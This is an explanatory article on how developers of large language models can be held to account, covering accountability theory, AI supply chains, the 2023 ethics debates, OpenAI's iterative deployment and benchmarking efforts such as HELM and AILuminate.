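# Accountability practices for developers of large language models

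## What does it mean to hold the developer of a language model to account?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text. It is trained on an enormous body of writing, from which it learns which words tend to follow which. The same model can then draft letters, write software or answer medical questions. Researchers call such a model a foundation model because other people can adapt it to many tasks. A model's developer is the organisation that trains it and decides how to release it, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that builds a product or service on a model, whether its own or another developer's.

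An organisation is accountable to people outside it when it must explain its conduct to them, they can question and judge the explanation, and it may face consequences if it has fallen short. Scholars worked out much of this idea for governments and public agencies. Applying it to language models is difficult, largely because of how companies make and sell them.

### From training data to product

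The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, divides the development of a general-purpose AI system into six stages. Developers first collect and clean the training data, filtering out duplicates and some harmful material. In pre-training, they run the data through the model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but no consistent way of answering. In post-training, the developer trains the base model further on narrower sets of examples and rewards the outputs that people prefer, pausing to run tests, until the results meet a specification that the developer has usually chosen itself.

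The fourth stage, integration, turns a model into a system. In the experts' example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several of OpenAI's models with a chat window, web access and content processing. The developer then releases the system, and afterwards monitors its use and updates it. In practice the stages overlap, and different companies sometimes handle different stages.

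A developer can release a model in two main ways. It can offer API access, which lets customers send requests to a model that stays on the developer's servers, where the developer can monitor how customers use it and cut them off. Or it can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. The developer cannot recall the weights once it has published them.

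Building a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a firm that wants a chatbot will often rent a model instead. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) described how the customer's application sends data to the provider, whose machines compute a reply for the application to use. One of the paper's examples was copywriting software that repackaged OpenAI's GPT-3. Providers typically made few or no checks on who their customers were or what they intended.

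### Who answers to whom

Bovens, a scholar of public administration, gives an influential definition of accountability in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), which concerns the European Union. The paper traces the word to bookkeeping. In 1085 William I made the property holders of England provide a count of what they owned. Rulers now account to citizens instead, but accountability still needs two parties. An actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which may be a parliament, a court, an audit office or a single journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences.

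Scholars have disputed whether the definition of accountability should include consequences. Bovens includes them, arguing that the possibility of a sanction distinguishes being held to account from non-committally providing information. Sanctions can include fines, a minister's forced resignation, or the collapse of a career after bad publicity. The forum does not have to impose the sanction itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to act.

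*Accountability in artificial intelligence* (Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi, 2023) breaks accountability for AI into seven questions and illustrates them with a bank that uses AI to grant loans. The loan is the context. The bank (who) answers to a customer (to whom) for its creditworthiness algorithm (about what) because the data behind it are discriminatory (according to what standard). The customer requests an explanation (how) and may get the decision revised (what follows).

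Bovens's list of conditions has no counterpart to the question about standards, which may be the hardest to answer for language models. A court reviewing a loan decision can apply discrimination law, but there is much less agreement on how often a general-purpose chatbot may be wrong about medicine before its developer is at fault.

Holding a developer to account also raises the question of why a private company should answer to the public. Bovens was concerned with people who exercise public authority, and Novelli and colleagues treat accountability as a counterweight to delegation, in which someone who hands over a task may then ask how it went. Developers fit this awkwardly because the public never delegated anything to them. But Bovens allows for forums that delegated nothing, such as courts. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* that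 people harmed by an actor's faulty conduct, or their representatives, deserve a place in the forum. If they are right, a developer can owe an account to harmed users of a product that it did not build and may never have heard of.

### Responsibility, liability and transparency

In everyday speech, people confuse accountability with related ideas such as moral responsibility and liability. Moral responsibility can be private, as when an engineer feels responsible for a model's errors and tells no one. Accountability requires outside scrutiny, and Novelli and colleagues hold that an actor that answers only to itself is not accountable. Liability is a narrower idea, a legal duty to compensate for harm, and a company can pay a settlement without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people frequently conflate liability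 with responsibility and overlook a great deal when they do.

Transparency is easily confused with accountability because developers publish a good deal. Many issue a system card, a document about a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Bovens regards open information as a prerequisite of accountability, since a forum needs it to judge an actor's conduct. But publishing information does not make a developer answer to any particular forum. Nobody has to read a system card, and the developer does not have to reply to anyone who does.

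It is less clear whether a voluntary practice can count as accountability. Bovens accepts obligations that an actor imposes on itself, such as voluntary audits. Novelli and colleagues hold that the actor must recognise the forum's authority, and that otherwise it is only reporting as a favour. One way to reconcile these views is to ask whether a developer that has volunteered for scrutiny can withdraw once the questions become awkward.

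### Many hands, many uses and one holder of the evidence

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the paper by Cooper and colleagues, warned in 1996 that computers were eroding accountability. One reason she gave was the problem of many hands. When many people contribute to a harmful outcome, its most visible cause is often far removed from the decisions that led to it.

Bovens describes how courts and regulators can roughly solve the problem within a single organisation by holding the organisation itself to account, without working out which official did what. Cobbe and colleagues show that this falls short for AI services, because several organisations contribute to the result, each controlling its own component, and each may know little about a firm even one or two steps away. They call this limit on what a firm can know the accountability horizon.

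*Position is Power* (2025) gives the example of system prompts, which are standing instructions that accompany whatever the user types. Every firm in the supply chain can add one and sees only its own, but the combination shapes the answer. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) adds that firms keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial reasons, and that some risks arise only when one firm's technology interacts with another's. It proposes dividing responsibility according to each firm's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. This seems fair, but it requires a record of who supplied what to whom, and *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that empirical work on these relationships was still underdeveloped.

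The division of labour also affects how engineers see their duties. For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open source and academia. The engineers often did not see the questions in responsible-AI guidelines as theirs to address. Cooper and colleagues are more hopeful about tracing a harm through reused models to its source, which they consider a technical challenge that people can meet.

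The generality of language models makes responsibility for harm harder to trace. Developers design these models without a particular purpose in mind, and harm can come from a mismatch between that general design and a deployer's specific use. A developer may share the blame if it never stated the limits of proper use. Errors are also hard to classify as faults. Cooper and colleagues imagine a skin-cancer detector that is 94 per cent accurate in tests. As long as it performs at that level, its makers can describe every misclassification as expected. The developer of a language model can say the same of a false answer, and a forum would need detailed test results to tell an expected error from one caused by carelessness.

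The developer holds most of those results. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the public and policymakers know little about how companies develop, evaluate and safeguard most advanced models, particularly those used only internally. Some of this secrecy protects legitimate trade secrets, but it also leaves developers in control of most of the evidence needed to judge them.

### A chatbot that gives bad advice

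Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a chatbot on a model it rents from a developer. A customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee, and the chatbot replies that it is. Taking the two drugs together raises the risk of serious bleeding, and the customer is hospitalized.

The pharmacy is the obvious firm to hold to account because its name is on the product, but the failure could have several causes. The model may have been weak on drug interactions from the start, or the developer may have updated it a week earlier, after the pharmacy had finished its own checks. It's also possible that the model normally adds a warning to such answers but left it out because the pharmacy's system prompt asked for short, reassuring replies. In that case, both firms contributed, and neither could see the whole failure alone.

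Suppose that nobody outside the developer can see its tests. The developer says it tested the model thoroughly for medical safety, and the customer, the pharmacy and the judge have to take its word. A court may have full power to award damages, but without an account of the testing that it can check, it has no good basis for questioning the developer or judging its conduct.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) found a similar pattern in litigation over AI and other automated systems. Claimants must justify a request for access with evidence they can get only through that access. A company that is not a party to the lawsuit has stronger protection against such requests, and the developer would be in this position if the customer sued only the pharmacy. The developer may also have replaced the model by then.

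A general description of a language model may not give outsiders enough information to hold its developer to account. Cen and colleagues examined disputes over TrueAllele, a program for analysing DNA evidence, and found that courts declined to order disclosure of its source code in 21 of 24 proceedings. In one, the judges reasoned that published accounts of the method made the code less necessary. But when experts audited the code of FST, a comparable program, they found a design choice that was missing from its documentation and overstated the likelihood of guilt. Courts may treat language models differently, but a working language model can also differ from the method its developer describes.

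In a different case, the developer publishes all its tests, which show that the model gave unsafe answers to one in ten questions about blood thinners. Journalists report the figure, pharmacists condemn it, and the developer answers all their questions. But its contract disclaims liability, no regulator has authority over it, and its customers have no other supplier. The missing part of accountability here is consequences, because the developer can agree with its critics and carry on as before. Cases with no consequences at all are probably rare, since Bovens counts informal ones, such as a damaged reputation. But that also makes his condition easy to meet, and a day of bad headlines may do little to change how a large company tests its next model.

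### Practices that could supply the missing parts

Around 2023, some AI ethics writers argued that developers must answer for their models. The practices they proposed address different parts of the accountability relationship, but the consequences for developers come from other sources.

| Practice | What it involves | Part of the relation it is meant to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarking | Scoring models on fixed sets of tasks | A common standard for judging a model |
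| Studies of risks to users | Observing how people use a model and are misled or harmed, and warning them | The harms a developer answers for, and the people it answers to |
| Reasoned release decisions | Choosing how openly to release a model, and what evidence would stop the release | A justification of the developer's conduct |
| Outside audits | Independent examination of a model or developer against stated criteria | Questioning and judgement |
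| Disclosure | Publishing information about data, tests and limits | The information a forum needs |
| Laws, lawsuits and commercial pressure | Fines, damages, orders and lost business | Consequences |

The power to penalise a developer has to come from legislatures, courts and customers. A developer could benchmark its models, study its users, justify its releases, let auditors in and publish the results without anyone gaining that power.

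## Why did AI ethics writers around 2023 say developers must answer for their models?

In November 2022 Meta released a public demo of Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, which soon produced a paper on the benefits of eating crushed glass. Meta withdrew the demo within three days, after members of the public pointed out risks such as disinformation (Solaiman, 2023, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*). OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November, and it passed a million users in less than a week (Timcke, 2023, *Generative Language Models and Social Progress*). Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, had to ban ChatGPT's answers temporarily because the chatbot gave convincing but wrong replies. Early in 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine and Google launched one called Bard.

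Several AI ethics writers concluded, for different reasons, that developers should have to answer for faults like these. Some of those reasons have held up better than others.

### The public as unpaid tester

Nine days after ChatGPT appeared, the magazine *Wired* published an essay by two researchers who study the harms of AI. Birhane and Raji (2022), in *ChatGPT, Galactica, and the Progress Trap*, argued roughly as follows:

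1. Language models fail in ways that hurt people, and researchers had documented many of these failures years earlier.
2. The failures follow from choices that the builders made and could have made differently.
3. A builder that releases a model and then asks the public to report its faults hands the work of finding them to people it does not pay. Much of that work falls on the people whom the model harms most.
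4. Builders should therefore document, analyse and curate their data before release, and hold back any product that fails the people it is most likely to harm.

Birhane and Raji's main example of harm was a Google search on how to handle a seizure. Google had built BERT, an early language model, into its search engine, and the results included instructions to hold the person down and put something in their mouth, though a rescuer should do neither. Birhane and Raji connected the error to language models' known weakness with the word "not". The researcher Allyson Ettinger had asked a model to complete short sentences such as "a robin is" and "a robin is not". It gave the same answers to both kinds, so it got every affirmative sentence right and every negative one wrong. The connection is plausible, but Birhane and Raji inferred it, and only Google could have traced the error to confirm it.

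Birhane and Raji complained that developers credited good output to a marvellous machine and blamed bad output on society, or on the data they happened to find. They were right that somebody chose the data and the release date. That does not mean developers could have avoided every error, since nobody knew how to train a model that never states a falsehood. But a developer that cannot remove a fault can still delay the release or stop advertising the model for uses where the fault is dangerous.

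The complaint about unpaid work is the most original part of the essay. After ChatGPT produced racist and misogynist text, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked users to help improve it. Birhane and Raji replied that scholars of colour, many of them Black women, and junior researchers with little funding already did much of this work. They also held that a wide range of people must probe a model before anyone can know its limits. A developer could arrange this without a general release or unpaid work by recruiting and paying such people first. The developer would still be choosing its own critics, which is one reason for wanting outside audits as well.

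Four months later, OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) supplied some evidence for the complaint. It reported that GPT-4 was 40 per cent more likely than GPT-3.5 to produce factual content. A main source of data for the improvement was ChatGPT output that users had flagged as incorrect, and OpenAI offered the better model to paying subscribers. The technical example is now out of date, since leading models no longer misread sentences about robins. This barely weakens the argument, which requires only that each release have some foreseeable faults.

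### Companies, not digital minds

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues had already argued that nobody answers for the text that language models produce. They described a language model as a "stochastic parrot", a system that strings words together according to how often they combine, without reference to meaning. Readers supply the meaning because they are used to fluent text coming from someone who meant it.

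One of their examples was a Palestinian man who wrote "good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. Facebook's translation software turned this into "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police arrested him. The software was not a chatbot, and the man did mean something by his post. But no one had written the translation, so the police had no author to ask what it meant.

Bender and colleagues also objected to the size of training sets. BERT learned from 16 gigabytes of text in 2019 and GPT-3 from 570 gigabytes a year later. A developer that gathers text faster than it can describe it builds up what they called documentation debt, where the data are undocumented and have grown too large to document. People harmed by the data then have no recourse, because nobody can say what the model learned from. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers budget for documentation at the start and collect only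 as much text as the budget covers. Leading developers did not take this advice and trained later models on far larger collections.

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter cited the Stochastic Parrots paper in support, and more than 2,000 people signed it within days. Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023), who wrote the paper, objected three days later in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*.

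AI ethics writers around 2023 argued that the harms of AI come from what people and corporations do. Companies were already exploiting workers, taking data without permission, producing large amounts of synthetic text and images, and concentrating power in a few hands. The writers argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" hides this because it encourages people to trust the output and blame the software. They concluded that "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders". They wanted regulation that would force companies to disclose their training data and model designs, and to make clear when people are looking at synthetic media.

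The conclusion that developers must answer for their models does not depend on describing the models as parrots, because a company that builds a highly capable system has at least as much to answer for as one that builds a feeble one. This matters because the low estimate of what language models could do has held up poorly as they have taken on hard work in mathematics and programming. Bender has kept to her description, and in a 2026 paper she still classes language models among "synthetic media generating machines".

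The claim that worrying about future catastrophe distracts people from present harm is harder to assess. Margaret Mitchell, one of the paper's authors, told Reuters that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*). Neither she nor her co-authors measured whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other.

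In 2022, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed researchers in natural language processing, the field that produced language models, for *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* About 36 per cent of respondents thought it plausible that decisions by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. The figure was 46 per cent among women and 53 per cent among respondents from under-represented minorities. These subgroups were small, but their answers hardly suggest that mainly people in comfortable positions fear catastrophe. Michael and colleagues guessed that these groups were more worried because of the harm AI was already doing to them.

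### A duty to measure

A developer's own staff made a third case for accountability. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) listed 21 risks in six areas and marked each as observed or anticipated. Most of the researchers worked at DeepMind, then Google's sister company.

| Risk area | Example | Where the risk comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | A model works less well for some social groups | Training text that includes harmful language and over-represents some groups |
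| Information hazards | A model reveals or correctly guesses private facts about someone | Private data in the training text, and the model's ability to infer |
| Misinformation | A user receives bad medical or legal advice | Training methods poorly suited to telling true statements from false ones |
| Malicious uses | A criminal produces personalised scams in bulk | People who intend harm |
| Human-computer interaction | A user overestimates a human-like chatbot and relies on it unsafely | Training goals and product design |
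| Automation, access and environment | Customer-service staff spend their days checking a model's output | Wide use across the economy, with unequal benefits |

Weidinger and colleagues gave practical reasons for placing much of the responsibility on developers. A model could go from research to product so quickly that outsiders had little time to prepare. Training one took rare skills and a great deal of computing power, and only a few groups could examine a model in its raw form. Often the same organisation trained the model and built the applications. If only the developer can look for a risk, they reasoned, the developer ought to look for it.

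If the duty covered only known risks, a developer could escape it by not looking for them. A sounder version would cover any risk that a competent developer could have found. A published list of risks helps show what those are. After 2021, the developer of a pharmacy's chatbot could not plausibly say it had never thought of bad medical advice as a risk.

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledged that benchmarks or other assessment tools existed for only some of the risk areas they listed, and that researchers had rarely studied how people behave with powerful chatbots. Stanford's HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, addressed part of this gap in 2022. Some of the risks are also difficult for any single developer to measure. A company can count how often its model leaks telephone numbers, but the model's effect on the quality of customer-service jobs depends on thousands of employers.

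Even a good measurement does not settle whether a model is fit for release. People disagree about what counts as toxic speech, so someone has to decide how much is acceptable. Weidinger and colleagues wanted many kinds of people to help set these thresholds, with stricter ones where the stakes are higher. They also warned that fixing one problem can worsen another. In earlier studies, methods for reducing toxic output had biased models against marginalised groups. A developer that reported only its toxicity score could have shown an improvement while concealing the added bias.

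Researchers took up the list widely. *The AI risk repository* (2024), which sorts risks that others had identified, used an updated version as its first framework, partly because researchers cited the taxonomy so often. The 2021 list deliberately left out the working conditions of the people who label training data, a form of exploitation that Gebru and colleagues later put near the top of their complaints. It also left out superintelligence and dangers that depended on capabilities several years away.

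### An uneasy agreement with writers on extreme risk

The pause letter was mainly about those omitted dangers. Its text, which Daily Nous' *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems* (2023) reproduced, asked whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation. It said that developers should build powerful systems only once there was good reason to believe that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable, and that systems with greater potential effects would need stronger justification. OpenAI had written that independent review might at some point be important before the training of future systems, and the letter said that point had come.

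On 30 May a shorter statement compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported that more than 350 researchers, executives and others had signed it, including Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind.

Despite the tone of their exchange, both camps put the burden of proof on developers and objected to leaving the decisions to "unelected tech leaders", a phrase that Gebru and colleagues quoted from the letter with approval. Both also supported watermarks and records of origin for synthetic media.

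The letter and the ethics writers differed on when developers should have to justify themselves. The letter focused on training, before a dangerous system exists, while the ethics writers were concerned with data, release and products already in use. They also differed on whose judgement should count. Gebru and colleagues wanted a say for immigrants facing automated border controls, workers traumatised by filtering chatbot output, artists and gig workers. They distrusted academics who depended on Silicon Valley for money, and would have had little reason to welcome a warning signed by the heads of the companies concerned.

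The difference also affects testing. A developer worried about catastrophe might check whether its model helps with weapons, while one worried about present harm might check whether it gives worse advice to speakers of some languages. A model could pass either test and fail the other. So although there is broad agreement that developers should test their models, there is less agreement about how to divide the testing budget.

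A pause alone would not have made any company accountable, since a company can stop training for six months without explaining anything. Mitchell also told Reuters that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. Without a measure of power, nobody could have judged whether a company had complied.

### What a developer can foresee

Developers' simplest reply was that a general-purpose tool has too many uses for its maker to anticipate. OpenAI wrote in April 2023 that, despite extensive research and testing, it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its technology.

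Developers cannot foresee every use of a model, which limits what they can fairly have to answer for but does not excuse much. Bender and colleagues had already argued that developers can study the people affected by a model's likely uses, even if they cannot study every use. They recommended the pre-mortem, in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to the causes. A developer can easily foresee that people will ask a chatbot about medicines, even if it may not foresee the particular customer who asks about ibuprofen and warfarin.

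The reply that developers could not have foreseen a harm is strongest when nobody had imagined the harm or when it came from a deployer's unusual product. The reply weakens with each release, because a developer that has watched millions of people use one model knows a good deal about how they will use the next.

### Whether misuse belongs to the misuser

When Meta took Galactica offline, its chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, said people could no longer "have some fun by casually misusing it". Birhane and Raji objected that criticism is not misuse. Still, there is a serious position behind LeCun's remark, which is that users are responsible for how they misuse a model. A person who uses a model to write scams has chosen to do so, and we do not usually blame the maker of a word processor for a blackmail letter.

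The position applies to only some cases. Neither the person who searched for help with a seizure nor the imagined pharmacy customer misused anything. Even for deliberate misuse, Weidinger and colleagues noted that design decisions affect which uses a model is suited to, and a developer can make harm easier or harder by choosing who gets access.

Researchers themselves were divided. Solaiman wrote that about half of those in natural language processing believed professionals should be responsible for the misuse of a system they had released. Her source was a survey in which Michael and colleagues asked whether it is "unethical to build and publicly release a system" that "can easily be used in harmful ways". Of those who took a side, 59 per cent agreed at least weakly, including 74 per cent of women and 53 per cent of men, so "about half" understates the result. Michael and colleagues meant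 the question to measure responsibility for misuse, but it was about whether the release is wrong, and someone could answer yes while still blaming the misuser for what follows. They acknowledged that the question was vague about matters such as what counts as "easily".

The sample is another reason to be cautious about the figures. The 327 respondents, about 5 per cent of those eligible, had each published at least two papers in the field within about three years. Most were academics, and more than half lived in the United States. They answered in May and June 2022, before ChatGPT made the question concrete for the public.

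Only 41 per cent of the same researchers agreed that governments should regulate the development and deployment of language systems. Some of them evidently thought it was wrong to release an easily misused system but did not want a government to police it. That position leaves the matter to developers' consciences and does not require them to answer to anyone.

Researchers who considered misuse important did not always act to prevent it either. *Thorny Roses* (Kaffee, Arora and colleagues, 2023) reports a smaller survey from the same months, with 48 complete replies. About 77 per cent of respondents called malicious reuse somewhat or very important to their research, but only 46 per cent thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent it, 31.8 per cent said they did nothing, which was the most common answer.

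### Learning by releasing

OpenAI's most considered defence was that some faults appear only in use. The company began giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020. In an account of the first two years, it wrote that it had learned things about use and abuse that it could not have learned without deployment. By 2023 it described a general policy of iterative deployment. The company releases a model to a steadily widening group, which gives society time to adjust. It keeps the model on its own servers so that it can watch for misuse, and makes corrections as it learns.

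OpenAI offered this in addition to testing before release. It said it had spent more than six months working on GPT-4's safety between training and release, and that the model was 82 per cent less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for disallowed content. The dispute with Birhane and Raji was therefore about how much a developer can learn before release, and who bears the consequences of problems it discovers afterwards.

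OpenAI had a good case on the first point. Solaiman, who was not defending the company, agreed that some effects of a model may be undetectable before people use it. But she added that after release, an effect may be hard to trace to a particular system. A developer learns from a release only if someone notices the harm and connects it to the model. Society learns less, because the developer keeps the record of what users asked and what the model replied on its own servers.

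ChatGPT also doesn't fit the description well. OpenAI had worked with smaller groups for two years, but ChatGPT's audience didn't grow gradually, as it gained a million users in its first week.

In an opinion piece for The Hill, one writer imagined a drug company announcing that it would deal with its product's known safety problems through gradual iterative deployment. The writer argued that nobody would accept this, because drug companies have to make a case for safety and effectiveness before they sell. The comparison is fair about consent and oversight, since people in a drug trial have agreed to take part and a regulator decides whether the drug may go on sale, whereas OpenAI judged its own results. It is less fair about testing, because a drug treats particular conditions, and no trial could establish that a chatbot is safe for everything people might ask of it.

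The defence is stronger when the steps between models are small and the developer can undo its mistakes. OpenAI's later statement *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the first point. The company initially withheld GPT-2, an early model, because it then expected AI to advance in a sudden leap, which called for great caution with the systems of that time. It now expects a series of smaller advances, in which it learns from each release how to make the next one safe. Learning from releases works well enough for a rude or inaccurate chatbot, which the developer can correct within days, but it works badly for a harm that is severe the first time it happens.

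OpenAI has partly accepted this. In December 2023 its head of preparedness, Aleksander Mądry, told a US Senate forum that much of the company's understanding had come from iterative deployment. He also described a team devoted to catastrophic risk, where learning from mistakes is least attractive. In the later statement, OpenAI goes further and says that the risks of some future models may be unacceptable even given their benefits. It might then restrict such a model to trusted users, or release only tools that the model helped develop. To help make that judgement, OpenAI would use a framework that it wrote and can revise.

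## What can large-scale benchmarking establish?

In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was more factual than GPT-3.5. OpenAI had picked the questions, the scoring and the model to compare against, and customers could not learn from the result how GPT-4 compared with a rival's model. Outsiders can make that comparison themselves with a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

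By 2022 researchers had hundreds of benchmarks to choose from, and different developers used different ones. The papers that introduced Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model, for example, had no test in common. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues tried to replace these separate selections with one broad set of tests, HELM, which they ran on 30 models from 12 organisations. Until then the average model had results for only 17.9 per cent of HELM's core tests, even counting scores reported in other researchers' papers. The team raised this to 96.0 per cent, and technical problems with particular models prevented the remaining tests.

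### How HELM worked

Earlier benchmarks were mostly collections of datasets with one score each, usually for accuracy. Liang and colleagues, a team at Stanford University, first listed what people might want from a language model and then decided which parts of the list to test. They proceeded as follows:

1. They described possible uses, which they called scenarios, by task, type of text and language. Answering questions about doctors' clinical notes in English would be one scenario. The tasks came from the subject areas of a large research conference.
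2. They selected 16 core scenarios, favouring tasks that ordinary users would recognise. These cover answering questions, searching for information, summarising, judging whether a text is positive or negative, detecting toxic comments and sorting other kinds of text.
3. They applied seven metrics to each core scenario wherever they could, which gave them 98 of the 112 possible combinations.
4. They gave every model the same prompts. A prompt typically contained five solved examples followed by a new question.
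5. They added 26 narrower scenarios to examine particular skills and risks, including reasoning, disinformation and the copying of copyrighted text.
6. They published every prompt and every reply, along with the software.

One core scenario is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. In one anatomy question, the model must choose whether anabolism, catabolism, tolerance or homeostasis describes the body's ability to maintain its normal state. A model that picks homeostasis earns a point for accuracy. The other metrics come from the same scenarios, so a reader can see whether a model does better on one metric but worse on another.

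| Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often the model's answer is right |
| Calibration | Whether the probabilities that the model assigns to its answers match how often they are right |
| Robustness | Whether accuracy survives small changes to the input, such as typing errors |
| Fairness | Whether accuracy survives changes such as a switch of dialect |
| Bias | Whether the model's text favours some social groups or repeats stereotypes about them |
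| Toxicity | How often the model produces abusive text |
| Efficiency | How much time and computing power the model needs |

Liang and colleagues also noted that they had tested only in English, had no metric for trustworthiness and had not studied conversation. The last gap mattered almost immediately, because ChatGPT was released in the same month as HELM.

The benchmarking took 4,939 runs, each testing one model on one scenario. The team paid $38,001 for access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of processor time for the open ones. This is very little compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars it costs to build a leading model, so a university could afford to check the industry's work.

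### Failures that an accuracy score hides

On NarrativeQA, which tests understanding of books and film scripts, a model from Microsoft and NVIDIA called TNLG v2 came third with 72.6 per cent. Liang and colleagues then altered the inputs in ways that should not affect the answer, such as adding typing errors, and the model's score fell to 38.9 per cent. The lower figure reflects the model's worst result across several altered versions of each question. Real users would probably see performance somewhere in between, but a developer that reported only the 72.6 per cent would not have warned them that performance could drop.

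Another scenario tested how well models predict the text of tweets. The measure is bits per byte, roughly the amount of information in each character that a model fails to predict, so lower is better. Meta's OPT was the most accurate model, but it scored 1.506 bits per byte on tweets in White English and 2.114 on tweets in African American English, about 40 per cent more. Liang and colleagues found consistent gaps of this kind in every model wherever they had information about the writers. Predicting tweets is a different task from answering questions, so the result does not show that Black users get worse advice, but it gives developers good reason to check whether they do.

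Accuracy and bias could also rise together. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was by far the most accurate model on BBQ, a test of social bias, at 89.5 per cent. But when a question did not contain enough information to answer, its errors followed common prejudices. Only the next two most accurate models showed the same pattern.

### What a common test takes out of the developer's hands

A developer that tests its own model can choose an easy test, set favourable conditions and publish only the results it likes. HELM took all three choices away from the developers of the models it covered, which is the main reason a common test helps hold developers to account.

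The choice of test conditions can decide a benchmark result. HellaSwag tests common sense by asking a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage. Meta could truthfully have reported that its model OPT scored either 79.1 per cent or 30.2 per cent, which is close to random guessing. Liang and colleagues got the higher score when they presented each possible answer in a separate prompt, and the lower one when they presented the answers together, as in an exam.

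Publishing the replies also let anyone who doubted a score read what the model had written and mark it again. Journalists and regulators can rarely do this with a developer's own tests.

Developers still had some control over whether outsiders could test their models. HELM required only that testers could send a model text and receive a reply, without access to its weights or training data, and 17 of the 30 models were available only on those terms. Another three were closed to the public. HELM did not include Google's PaLM or DeepMind's Gopher, although Liang and colleagues expected both to be quite accurate.

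Testing models on the same benchmark makes it possible to rank them, but someone still has to decide what score is good enough. Even if one model gives dangerous advice half as often as another, a pharmacy may have good reason to use neither.

### What came after HELM

The Stanford team later introduced HELM Lite, a smaller version with ten scenarios. The team was still updating the leaderboard in May 2025, when Hasan, Babar and colleagues (2025) retrieved the results for *Pitfalls of Evaluating Language Models with Open Benchmarks*, but the top scores belonged to models from 2024 or earlier.

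No single benchmark seems to have taken over HELM's original role of covering every leading model. In *Benchmark Health Index*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found 416 different tests in the official technical reports of 117 models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only 56 of those models had scores for the test they rated most highly, Humanity's Last Exam, which is a set of very hard academic questions. Zhu and colleagues complain of selective reporting, much the same problem HELM addressed in 2022.

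For safety, the most developed successor is AILuminate, from the industry association MLCommons. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes its first full version, which tests how a chatbot responds to prompts that invite harmful replies. The prompts cover 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, weapons of mass harm, self-harm, defamation and unsafe specialist advice on matters such as health and law. A group of language models trained for the purpose judges whether each reply breaks the rules, and people check a small percentage of the judgements. The chatbot is graded overall and for each hazard, on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent.

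Buyers can use the grades more easily than HELM's tables. AILuminate also tests finished systems, so a pharmacy could in principle test its own chatbot, including the system prompt. But each test has only one prompt and one reply. AILuminate could catch a chatbot that wrongly approves ibuprofen for someone who mentions warfarin in the same message, but would miss one that makes this mistake only when the warfarin was mentioned three messages earlier. The first version also covered only American English. Ghosh and colleagues warn that "no evaluation system can guarantee safety".

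MLCommons developed the standard in a working group that anyone could join. Percy Liang, who led HELM, was one of the group's three chairs. Many of the other contributors worked for companies that build or sell AI, including Google, Meta and NVIDIA. Their involvement probably makes companies more willing to accept the grades. It also means the industry helped decide which hazards count and where the boundaries between grades lie.

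### Questions that the model has already seen

If a model's training data contain the questions from a benchmark, which researchers call contamination, the model can score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Contamination can be accidental, because developers collect training text from the web, where people post benchmarks.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose that a model would answer 70 per cent of a benchmark's questions correctly if it had never seen any of them. A fifth of the questions were in its training data, and it has memorised the answers. It gets all of those right and 70 per cent of the remainder, so its reported score is:

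(0.20 × 100) + (0.80 × 70) = 76 per cent

The developer has not lied, but its model now ranks above an uncontaminated rival that would score 74 per cent on fresh questions. Anyone who knows that a fifth of the questions leaked can work back to the 70 per cent. Outsiders usually cannot do this unless the developer discloses the overlap between its training data and the test. Liang and colleagues acknowledged that they had a limited understanding of how much contamination affected their own results.

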